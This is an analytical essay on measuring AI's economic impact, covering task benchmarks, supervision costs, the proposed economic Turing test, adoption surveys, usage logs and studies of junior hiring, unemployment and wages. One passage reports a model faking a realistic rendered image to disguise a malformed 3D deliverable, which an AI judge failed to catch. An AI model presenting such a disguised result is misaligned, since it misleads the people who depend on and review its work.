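In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the disagreement to each team choosing its own tasks. They instead built almost 5,000 workplace scenarios from 130 O*NET tasks in nine occupations. In each scenario, an agent must use software tools in the right order with the right inputs. The open model Kimi-k2.5 made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. It averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the overall workflow and 3.7 for keeping its claims consistent with the tools' output, but it rarely scored highly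 on every measure in the same scenario.

This pattern matters because errors accumulate. If a job needs five tool calls and each has an independent 60% chance of being right, all five will be right only 8% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, but a reasonable plan can still end in an unusable result. With help from a simulated user, the agent completed more of the workflow but made more mistakes in its tool calls.

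The index is weak evidence about the absolute level of capability. Kimi-k2.5 wrote the scenarios, attempted them, and simulated the tools and the user. A language model then graded the attempts. O*NET determined the general task, but Kimi-k2.5 determined most of what made each scenario easy or hard. The index also has no finished products to inspect. Its main advantage is that other researchers can rerun it cheaply with different models.

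### From a test score to a job

A fair criticism of these tests is that their makers chose tasks that are easy to package and grade. GDPval leaves out physical work, proprietary software and communication between people. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes work that requires teamwork or talking to the client. An agent that scored 100% on both could still perform poorly in a job that involves the work they exclude.

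The choice of tasks in a test may distort the measured rate of improvement less than the measured level of performance. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) gathered over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET. It found that AI was improving gradually across a wide range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of them. If so, progress on a reasonable sample of office work should be some guide to progress on the rest. It is a much weaker guide to progress on physical or interpersonal work.

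A more serious problem is that GDPval requests specify the task and include the necessary files, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. One reply is that employers can give AI more context, as they do when briefing a new colleague. Freelancers also start with little knowledge of the client, so the self-contained briefs in the Remote Labor Index are fairly realistic for freelance work.

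Epoch AI has tried to close the gap by testing models on its staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to find context and use tools, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available marks. That is impressive for unfiltered work, but the score can overstate how close a report is to publication if fixing it means starting again.

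The cost of supervision can be worked out from GDPval's data. Let $H$ be the time an expert needs to do a task, $M$ the model's time, $R$ the time to review its work and $w$ the chance that the work is good enough. If the expert tries the model once and redoes the task after a failure, the expected time is

$$T = M + R + (1-w)\,H$$

On average, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task ($H$), and reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes ($R$). GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as an expert if nobody checked its work, but with review and a success rate of 39%, the speed-up was only 1.12 times. The older GPT-4o succeeded so rarely that using it made the expert slower. With the other numbers unchanged, a success rate of 74% would give a speed-up of about 1.85 times, and a model that never failed would give only about 3.6 times, because someone would still spend an average of 109 minutes reviewing each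 task.

These figures somewhat understate the savings from AI, because firms also review human work and people get faster at checking as they learn which errors a model tends to make. But the calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in medicine or law might outweigh the savings from hundreds of good results.

The largest savings therefore depend on whether firms can stop checking everything or let AI do the checking. So far, the evidence on automated checking is discouraging. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a bathroom, but the actual 3D model was malformed. Catching this requires opening and inspecting the 3D file, and the models are weak at that kind of computer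 use. The judge still ranked the models correctly, so it could be useful for tracking progress.

AI that does a task well can also cost too much to use, as in Esposito and Zhang's model. Robotics is the clearest case. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots or language models could do or speed up about 80% of job tasks, weighted by working time, but that robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of tasks. For generative AI, Arnon assumes that firms will eventually find it worthwhile to automate 23% of the exposed tasks, which reduces his estimate from 40% of the economy to just under 10%. Prices change quickly, so a capability indicator should probably record the cost per success as well as the success rate.

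### The economic Turing test

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a test that would address most of these objections. *Economic Turing Test*, an online summary, describes an employer who hires an agent for a particular job for one to three months and only afterwards learns that it was a machine. The agent passes for that job if it did the work acceptably. Mann would consider AI transformative once agents could pass for 50% of jobs, weighted by pay. He also mentions faster world economic growth as a sign. He gives even odds of reaching the 50% threshold by about 2028.

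The threshold resembles Karnofsky's condition about tasks that earn more than half of total wages, but it applies to whole jobs. This makes it much harder to meet, because an employer might notice if even a small part of the work went undone. The test also includes things that GDPval leaves out, such as unclear instructions, working with colleagues, changing priorities and the consequences of earlier mistakes.

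Researchers would first need a basket of jobs that represents the economy, weighted using payroll data. They would also have to decide how to count physical work. If they counted every physical job as a failure and cognitive occupations received 70% of wages, agents would have to pass in jobs that account for about 71% of cognitive wages to reach the threshold.

Hiding from employers whether a worker is an AI would be difficult. GDPval's graders could sometimes have guessed from the style of a piece of work which model had written it, and an agent that finished a day's work in five minutes would be easy to identify. To avoid detection, an agent would need to attend video calls, pass identity checks and work at a human pace. Deceiving employers would also be unethical and often illegal, so they would have to agree beforehand to receive either a person or a machine, and some would then look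 for signs of which they had. Work that requires a professional licence or access to confidential records might be impossible to include.

The researchers would need a rule for passing, such as whether the employer would extend the contract, and a comparison group of human hires, because some of them would fail too. They would also have to check that nobody was quietly correcting the agents' work and that an agent cost no more than a person. A trial with 100 agents and 100 people for three months each would add up to 50 years of paid work. If half of the agents passed, the margin of error would still be about ten percentage points either way, and larger if jobs were weighted by pay.

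Three months is also too short to establish reliability. If an agent makes a ruinous mistake once a year on average, about 78% of three-month trials would end before it made one. Employers have the same problem with new staff, but they can check references and qualifications, and a person's flaws aren't repeated across thousands of identical copies, as an agent's can be.

Critics mentioned in the *Economic Turing Test* summary object that 50% is arbitrary, that weighting by money favours office work, and that agents might be able to do half of all jobs long before organisations were ready to hire them. Mann replies that the exact threshold matters less than whether AI is causing large changes in output and society. That is a reasonable defence of a round number, but it doesn't answer the objection about organisations, which also applies to Karnofsky's condition. Only records of what firms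 use AI for can show whether their use of it matches what it can do.

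## Records of how much work is done with AI

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, explains that three American surveys from late 2025 produced different adoption rates because they counted different things. About 18% of firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. In a survey of individuals, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their job. In the third survey, 78% of employees worked at firms whose executives reported using some form of AI. None of these figures is the share of work that AI does. To better estimate that share, researchers have to ask about tasks and hours, or look at what people type into AI systems.

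### The Census Bureau's survey of firms

The US Census Bureau contacts about 200,000 businesses every two weeks for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, drawing on a sample of 1.2 million. Around 20,000 answered each of the last four rounds of 2025. The Bureau has asked about AI since September 2023, but it has changed the wording of its questions.

The US Census Bureau's business survey at first asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) points out that this excluded common uses such as preparing marketing material or organising accounts. With this wording, the share of businesses answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the share was 17.3%. A chart that joins the two series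 will therefore show adoption rising by nearly three quarters in about two months, mostly because the question changed.

Multiplying the old figures by a constant cannot repair the break, because the change affected industries differently. Allen found that the reported rate rose by 159% in manufacturing but by only 47% in professional services. The usable series therefore starts in November 2025. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the Census results, gives 25.0% for the two weeks ending 1 November 2026, almost eight percentage points higher than a year earlier.

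Even in that series, the wording changed again. In the round that began on 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau started asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) wondered whether this would affect the answers. So far it doesn't seem to have. The national rate went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%. Earlier in the year it had changed more, from 18.9% to 17.5%, between two rounds with identical wording.

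In these rates, a bakery with three employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. According to Allen, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but have 56% of the employees. They are also more likely to use AI, at 40.7% compared with 21% to 24% in the size groups below 50 employees, according to Willison's averages of the six rounds up to early October 2026. Applying Allen's size distribution to these averages gives a rate of about 23% if every firm counts equally, and about 34% if firms are weighted by number of employees.

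*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports the same pattern for November 2025 to January 2026, with 18% of firms using AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. The weighted figure is the share of workers whose firm uses AI, and many of them may never use it themselves. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau asked about.

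### The survey of workers

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming instead question workers through their Real-Time Population Survey, which covers about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online each quarter. It copies much of its wording from the government's main household survey so that they can compare the results. The respondents come from a commercial panel, not a random sample of the population, but their answers about hours, earnings and working from home closely match official figures.

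The core question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and those who answer yes then report how often and for how long. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that 39.2% of employed adults in the second quarter of 2026 had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. The 41% in Allen's note is higher because it also includes people who hadn't used it in the previous week. The comparable weekly figure in November 2025 was 35.2%, and only 12% of workers had used it daily.

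The share of work hours is much smaller. Workers used generative AI in 6.3% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% about a year and a half earlier. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, they use AI for roughly 16% of their work time, or six and a half hours in a forty-hour week.

To estimate time savings, the survey asks people who used AI in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same amount of work without it. Non-users count as saving no time. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that savings rose from 1.4% of total work hours in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, with almost no change in the final quarter. Taken at face value, this means that work that took 6.3 hours with AI would have taken about 8.5 hours without it.

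These self-reported time savings may be inaccurate. Respondents have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI, which is hard for anyone who has used it for the same task for a year. The highest bracket they can choose is "more than 4" hours, so someone who saves five hours and someone who saves thirty give the same answer. This cap didn't matter much when people used chatbots to tidy up emails, but it could hide large savings among people who leave agents running all day.

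Time saved with AI also doesn't necessarily lead to more output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), a survey of Korean workers, found that AI reduced their working time by 3.8%, but the correlation between time saved and changes in output was close to zero. Workers mainly used the saved time for leisure on the job. A rise in time saved may therefore be real even if an employer can't see it.

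### Use by task

Since August 2025 the American survey has also covered individual tasks. Workers name their occupation, and the survey shows them the ten most important activities for it from O*NET. They select the ones they regularly do, then the ones they use generative AI for. A task's adoption rate is the share of workers who regularly do it that use generative AI for it.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues' *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), based on four survey rounds with nearly 14,000 employed respondents, describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". The share of workers who use AI is above 20% in four out of five occupations and for two out of five tasks, but no higher than 70% for any task. The St. Louis Fed's summary of the research, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), adds that this share reaches 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks. People who do very similar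 work therefore differ a great deal in whether they use AI.

Experience may explain part of it. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used AI for longer applied it to more tasks, and that people with at least one task well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that learning to use AI takes an initial effort, which a worker makes for one obvious application and doesn't have to repeat for others. If that is right, workers will use AI for more of their tasks for some time even if the models stop improving.

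Exposure scores account for between 5% and 53% of the variation in these adoption rates across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers use AI less than their scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules, and people with a lot of autonomy use it more.

The task rates are the closest available measure of the diffusion share in Korinek and colleagues' formula, but they give the share of people who use AI for a task, not the share of task instances done with AI. If 40% of people who write reports use AI to write them, but each uses it for one report in four, the adoption rate is 40% and the diffusion share is 10%.

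### The forecast for 2030

The LEAP panel's median forecast is that generative AI will assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, and its baseline comes from this survey. The panellists saw a baseline of 2%, but the published series begins at 4.1%, so the corrected baseline appears to be the right one for late 2024.

The error may have affected the forecast itself. A panellist who estimated the future level directly would probably have given the same answer with either baseline. But one who expected AI use to grow ninefold, from 2% to 18%, should have said 37% if the starting point was 4.1%. We don't know how many panellists reasoned in each way.

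The survey's later readings allow a rough check of these forecasts. If the share keeps adding points at the pace of the past year and a half, it will be about 12% in the middle of 2030. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will be close to 20%. The median expert's forecast of 18% by then requires growth of about 30% a year from the current 6.3%, slightly less than the recent rate. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert also gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Both levels now look low, since even the straight-line projection passes them by about 2029.

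### Why the surveys disagree

| Survey | What it counts | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that used AI in any business function in two weeks | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Employees of such firms | 32% (November 2025 to January 2026) |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Employees of firms that use any of several AI technologies | 78% (November 2025) |
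| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who used generative AI for their job last week | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Work hours in which generative AI assisted | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) |

Much of the disagreement between surveys comes from what each one counts. For example, suppose 100 people use AI at a firm with 1,000 employees, and nobody uses it at nine other firms with ten employees each. The adoption rate could correctly be reported as 10% of firms, 92% of firms weighted by employment, or 9% of workers.

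The 78% figure comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta conducts among executives. Allen thinks the mix of firm sizes probably accounts for a considerable share of the gap between this figure and the Census Bureau's 18%. The Census working paper suggests it accounts for less than that. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the rate from 18% to 32%, which still leaves a gap of 46 points.

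The survey questions probably explain much of the remaining difference. The Atlanta survey lists seven categories, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing, so a firm can count as an AI user without using a chatbot. Only 54% of employees worked at firms that used large language models. The respondents also differ. In late 2025, 10% to 11% of Census respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI, but counting all of those firms as users would have raised the unweighted rate to only about 29%. Executives might know more, but Allen notes that they may feel pressure to report using AI because it makes the firm sound efficient.

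Firms also seem to miss some of their own workers' AI use. In the Census supplement, firms where workers use AI for work tasks accounted for 41% of employment. But in the other survey, about 41% of workers said they personally used generative AI for their jobs. If both figures were right and covered the same people, nearly everyone at those firms would have to use AI, and adoption rates for individual tasks are far too low for that. Some workers may use AI without telling anyone, and the person who fills in the Census form may take "use" to mean something more substantial. The other survey's online panel may also attract people who are keener on AI than average, although its estimates of ChatGPT use agree with those from a survey that samples addresses at random.

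Of these figures, the one for hours is the most relevant to the share of work that AI performs, and it is also the smallest. Surveys of executives also find few hours of use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69% of firms used AI but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

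### Usage logs and observed exposure

AI companies can use their conversation logs to study what people use AI for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published research that uses a classifier to match chats to O*NET tasks. This method doesn't depend on people's memories and covers far more activity than any survey could. But the logs contain no information about people who don't use the product, so they can't show what fraction of all instances of a task involve AI.

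The most influential indicator built from such logs is observed exposure, from Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, published by Anthropic. They construct it in five steps:

1. They take the list of tasks for each of about 800 occupations from O*NET.
2. They keep the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible in 2023 (labels E1 and E2).
3. They count how often each task appears in Claude logs from August and November 2025, dividing the count between tasks with very similar descriptions. A feasible task is "covered" if its work-related use passes a minimum level.
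4. They give a covered task full weight if the use is fully automated and half weight if AI is only assisting a person.
5. They average over the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the fraction of working time that each task takes.

In simplified form,

$$\text{observed exposure} = \sum_i w_i\, c_i\, a_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of working time spent on task $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the task is covered and 0 if not, and $a_i$ is 1 for automated use and 0.5 for assistance. Suppose that someone spends half their time on a task that Claude users automate, 30% on a task for which Claude only assists, and 20% on a feasible task that hardly appears in the logs. The observed exposure of the job is 50% plus 15%, or 65%.

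Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry workers are at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, are in occupations with an observed exposure of zero. Computer and mathematical occupations have a feasibility score of 94% but an observed exposure of 33%.

The 61-point gap may overstate how much work people in these occupations do without AI that could help, because observed exposure gives assistance half weight. In the example above, this weighting accounts for 15 of the 35 missing points. If all the recorded use in computing jobs were assistance, an observed exposure of 33% would mean that the covered tasks take up 66% of working time, so the true coverage is somewhere between 33% and 66%. That still leaves a gap of at least 28 points. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest legal constraints, special software and the need for human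 checking as possible reasons. For example, authorising drug refills has the highest feasibility rating, but they never saw Claude do it.

Coverage can also exaggerate AI's role. Once AI use for a task passes the minimum level, the whole task counts, even if most people still do it without AI. The 75% for programmers therefore doesn't mean that Claude does three quarters of programming. Korinek and colleagues multiply their observed-exposure figure by a diffusion share for this reason. Coverage can also understate AI's role in rare tasks, which may not appear in the sampled logs often enough to count even if everyone who does them uses AI.

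Claude's users are not typical of AI users, and they use it heavily for coding. A task that people mostly hand to ChatGPT or Copilot may look untouched in Claude's logs, and a change in Claude's market share could move the indicator without any change in how the economy works. Bick and colleagues compared the logs for Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot with their own survey and found that no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4 across tasks.

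Bick and colleagues trace much of this to the classifiers, which usually have no information about the user's occupation. They may classify a lawyer revising a contract and a scientist revising a paper alike, as someone editing a document. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written materials, although O*NET lists that task only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. The ten largest tasks accounted for 46% to 61% of use in the companies' data, but 22% in the survey. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupational scores built from chats, including Massenkoff and McCrory's, are probably inaccurate.

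Massenkoff and McCrory show that the ranking of occupations by observed exposure barely changes under many choices of thresholds and weights. That stability is useful for employment studies that compare the most and least exposed workers. But the ranking would stay the same if every score doubled, and none of their variations adds data on occupations missing from the logs. Observed exposure is therefore less reliable for measuring how much work AI does than for ranking occupations.

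### Code written by AI

Some AI companies also publish the share of their own code that AI writes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he said people had accepted AI's suggestions for well over 30% of the code. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had produced over 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026.

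These figures don't establish that Anthropic has automated more than twice as much programming as Google. They are more than a year apart, both companies sell AI coding tools, and neither figure comes from an outside audit. The count can also include both a feature that an agent was asked to build and the end of a line that an engineer began, which are very different uses of AI. A share of code doesn't measure deciding what to build, reviewing code or finding faults, which take up much of programmers' time. Anthropic separately tracks the share of its research that Claude leads.

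The share of code written by AI can also rise without AI replacing any human effort. If engineers still write 100 lines a week, as they did before, and AI adds 400 lines for internal tools that nobody would otherwise have built, AI's share is 80%.

### Work that would not have happened

None of the measures in this section records whether a person would have done the work if AI had not. If a shop owner has AI write a weekly newsletter, her shop counts as a firm using AI, she counts as a worker using AI, and the newsletter counts as a task in the logs. These counts are the same whether she used to pay a copywriter or had never sent a newsletter.

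The survey question about time saved comes closest, because respondents have to consider working without AI. But they estimate how long the same amount of work would have taken, which assumes they would have done it. The shop owner might truthfully answer that AI saved her three hours on the newsletter, even though she wouldn't have written it without AI.

Asking firms about automation doesn't settle the question either. In the Census supplement, 66% of firms using AI said they used it only to augment tasks, and 2% of firms reported that it had reduced employment. But a firm can automate a task and move the worker to other work, or report only augmentation and then hire fewer people the next year because each employee gets more done. Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 American workers in July 2026 and reported that AI was substituting for people in some tasks, but cautioned that this didn't necessarily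 mean workers were losing their jobs.

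## Jobs, unemployment and wages

AI can take over part of a person's work without eliminating their job. Their employer may give them other work, or sell more of what they produce. Employment and wage figures reflect the combined result of these adjustments.

### How automation affects employment

Automation reduces employment directly by displacing people from tasks. Three effects can offset the loss: lower costs can increase demand for the product, new tasks can appear, and displaced workers can move into other occupations.

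The effect of lower costs depends on how strongly customers respond to prices. In the earlier example based on Esposito and Zhang's model, AI does 30% of the tasks and people work 24% fewer hours per unit of output, so $\ell = 0.76$. Suppose that labour is the only cost and the price falls in proportion. If demand has a constant elasticity $\varepsilon$, meaning that sales rise by roughly $\varepsilon$% for each 1% fall in price, total working hours are multiplied by

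$$\ell^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

Hours fall by 13% with an elasticity of 0.5, don't change with an elasticity of 1, and rise by 15% with an elasticity of 1.5. The same technology can therefore shrink one occupation and expand another.

The timing of employment effects is also uncertain. Massenkoff and McCrory mention a model by Gans and Goldfarb in which these effects might appear only once AI has reached every task in a job to some degree. In that case, headcount in an occupation could stay flat for years while AI spreads through its tasks, then fall quickly.

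Even if many jobs disappear, unemployment may hardly change. The rise in the unemployment rate is roughly the share of workers displaced each year multiplied by the number of years they take to find another job. If automation eliminates 5% of jobs a year and people need three months to find new ones, unemployment is only 1.25 percentage points higher, even though the jobs lost over ten years equal half the number that existed at the start. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI automates 27% of labour tasks in three and a half years. If job losses matched that, three-month searches would add about two points to unemployment and year-long searches almost eight. These estimates depend as much on how fast people find work as on how much AI automates, and they assume that there are jobs to find.

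A small amount of automation can also hurt new graduates badly. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people, and each year 100 leave and 100 new recruits replace them. If AI lets employers do the same work with 3% fewer people, they can hire 70 that year and dismiss nobody. Existing staff notice little, but new graduates find 30% fewer openings.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Something like this may be happening in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records from ADP to follow a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They sort occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores.

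Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025.

Almost half of the 19% gap in young workers' employment between exposed and other occupations comes from growth in the other occupations, so exposed occupations lost less than 19% of their young workers. Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%, and employment at these firms across all ages rose by about 6%.

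The gap comes from slower hiring. Since 2022, young people in both the most and the least exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, a 2026 paper using other data, similarly reports that junior employment falls at firms that adopt AI, mainly because they hire fewer juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that young people's employment has fallen most in occupations where Claude users mostly automate tasks. They find no clear relationship between assistive use and young people's employment.

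A second analysis compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusts for other differences between them. The last column gives 1.96 standard errors, roughly the smallest gap the study could distinguish from chance.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Smallest statistically significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points | 7 points |
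| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | 8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points | 9 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points | 10 points |
| All three | 8.0 points | 11 points |

Only adjusting for education changes the estimate much. Education is hard to separate from AI exposure, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Education may also be part of how AI affects employment, if models are best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, and then the adjustment removes some of the real effect. But if the pandemic left recent graduates with weaker skills, the unadjusted estimate wrongly includes the effect of those weaker skills. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates, 18 points without the adjustment and 9 with it, as a range.

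The estimates show no comparable gap among experienced workers, but they do not rule out a smaller one. For ages 35 to 40, the estimate is close to zero, with a margin of error of about six points either way.

The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be large and have more AI-exposed jobs than average. Between 2022 and 2024, the payroll data show a gap of 13.2 points, but the Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows only 2.2, with a range that includes zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services and differ most on education, health and public administration. A revision to the survey's population weights may explain part of the difference. I would trust the 19% as evidence about white-collar employers like those in the sample, but not as an estimate for the whole country.

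### Remote work as a rival explanation

According to Fortune (2026), the junior share of new hires fell 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that it is premature to blame AI for this fall, because many of the jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, and remote work spread shortly before generative AI did. Using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the four countries between 2017 and 2025, the paper finds that the fall is more closely linked to remote and hybrid work than to AI. One possible reason is that juniors are harder to train and supervise at a distance.

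The economist David Deming notes in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. This is some evidence that AI did not start the decline. A New York Fed analysis, described in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), found that companies had become less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in recent graduates' unemployment.

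Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that adjusting for remote work reduces their estimate only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They find the same pattern in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The disagreement may therefore come from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements, and define juniors by the seniority of the role, while the payroll study defines them by age.

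In the payroll data, exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others early in the pandemic and had lost that advantage by November 2022. A return to normal could explain that decline, but exposed occupations have since fallen about another 17 points. Remote work could still explain some of this later fall, because it persisted after the pandemic.

Even with hundreds of millions of records, researchers can't clearly separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, because they are comparing only a few hundred occupations in which the two causes overlap. In the payroll study, adjusting for remote work raises the smallest detectable gap from about seven points to nine. The causes may also work together. Deming suggests that remote work split junior office jobs into routine digital tasks, which then became easier to give to AI.

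### Studies of unemployment

Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment as their main outcome because an unemployed person wants a job and hasn't found one, whereas a fall in one occupation's employment may only mean that people have moved to other occupations. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and the 30% with none. The gap between the two groups has barely changed since ChatGPT's release.

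They estimate that their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. A one-point rise in unemployment among the exposed quarter of workers would add only 0.25 points to the national rate, so the test is fairly sensitive. But it can't detect an effect that raises unemployment equally in both groups, as might happen if displaced office workers compete for restaurant jobs.

The result on young people's hiring is weaker. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in highly exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, which is only just statistically significant. The method can detect only effects of about that size or larger, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a quarter. Young people who were not hired into these occupations may also have stayed in their existing jobs, found different ones or gone back to university.

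The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looks for changes across the whole labour market. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and changes in the mix of occupations hadn't clearly followed AI's arrival, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The lab's earlier work found that the mix was changing at about the same pace as when computers and the internet spread, according to Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail, mais elle creuse un fossé entre juniors et seniors* (2026).

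These measures would show a large reorganisation of work but could easily miss the decline in young workers' employment found in the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of that study's sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall among these exposed young workers amounts to at most 0.6% of all jobs. The Yale results are therefore good evidence against mass displacement but weak evidence about entry-level work.

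*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, links surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their earnings and hours. Its 2025 version found no significant effect of chatbots on either and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. These results cover only the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which were weaker than later ones.

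Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, use the Current Population Survey to study unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree and have left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compare the summer of 2026 with previous summers. They find no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who want a job but aren't actively searching adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there is still no significant increase. They find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

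The survey reaches few such graduates. If it includes about 1,200 of them each month and 7% are unemployed, their unemployment rate would have to change by one to two percentage points from one summer to the next to stand out from sampling error. The survey would detect a severe shock to all graduates but might miss a moderate shock to some of them.

There are signs of such a shock. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) rates each college major by the AI exposure of the jobs its graduates usually take. It reports that initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13% for the most exposed graduates, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. If these graduates were a fifth of the total, a five-point fall would lower the employment rate for all graduates by only one point. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop also doesn't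 count as unemployed.

### Wages

Wages could show an effect of AI before employment does, but the evidence conflicts. The payroll study finds little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. But base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs, and employers may be slow to adjust it.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations. They estimated that real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less after 2023 in occupations highly exposed to AI, and found no detectable effect on employment. Only 11 occupations met their definition of highly exposed, which the economist Ben Zipperer told CNBC was too few to establish a convincing connection, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers' Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs*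 (2026).

The job site Indeed found the opposite in advertised pay. Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026) reports a 5.7% premium for AI-exposed jobs since ChatGPT's release, or 2.4% after further adjustments, including one for seniority. Average pay can rise because employers hire fewer juniors. If a firm has ten juniors on $50,000 and ten seniors on $100,000, the average is $75,000. With five juniors it is about $83,000, which is 11% higher, although nobody's pay has gone up.

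### Why layoff announcements are a poor indicator

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Business Today reports that employers cited AI for 54,836 cuts in 2025 and 116,175 in the first eight months of 2026, about 22% of all cuts announced in those eight months.

The count of layoffs attributed to AI depends on what employers say. An executive may blame AI for cuts that result from excessive hiring or pressure from investors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in February 2026 that some firms blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, according to Clubic. Other firms may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity.

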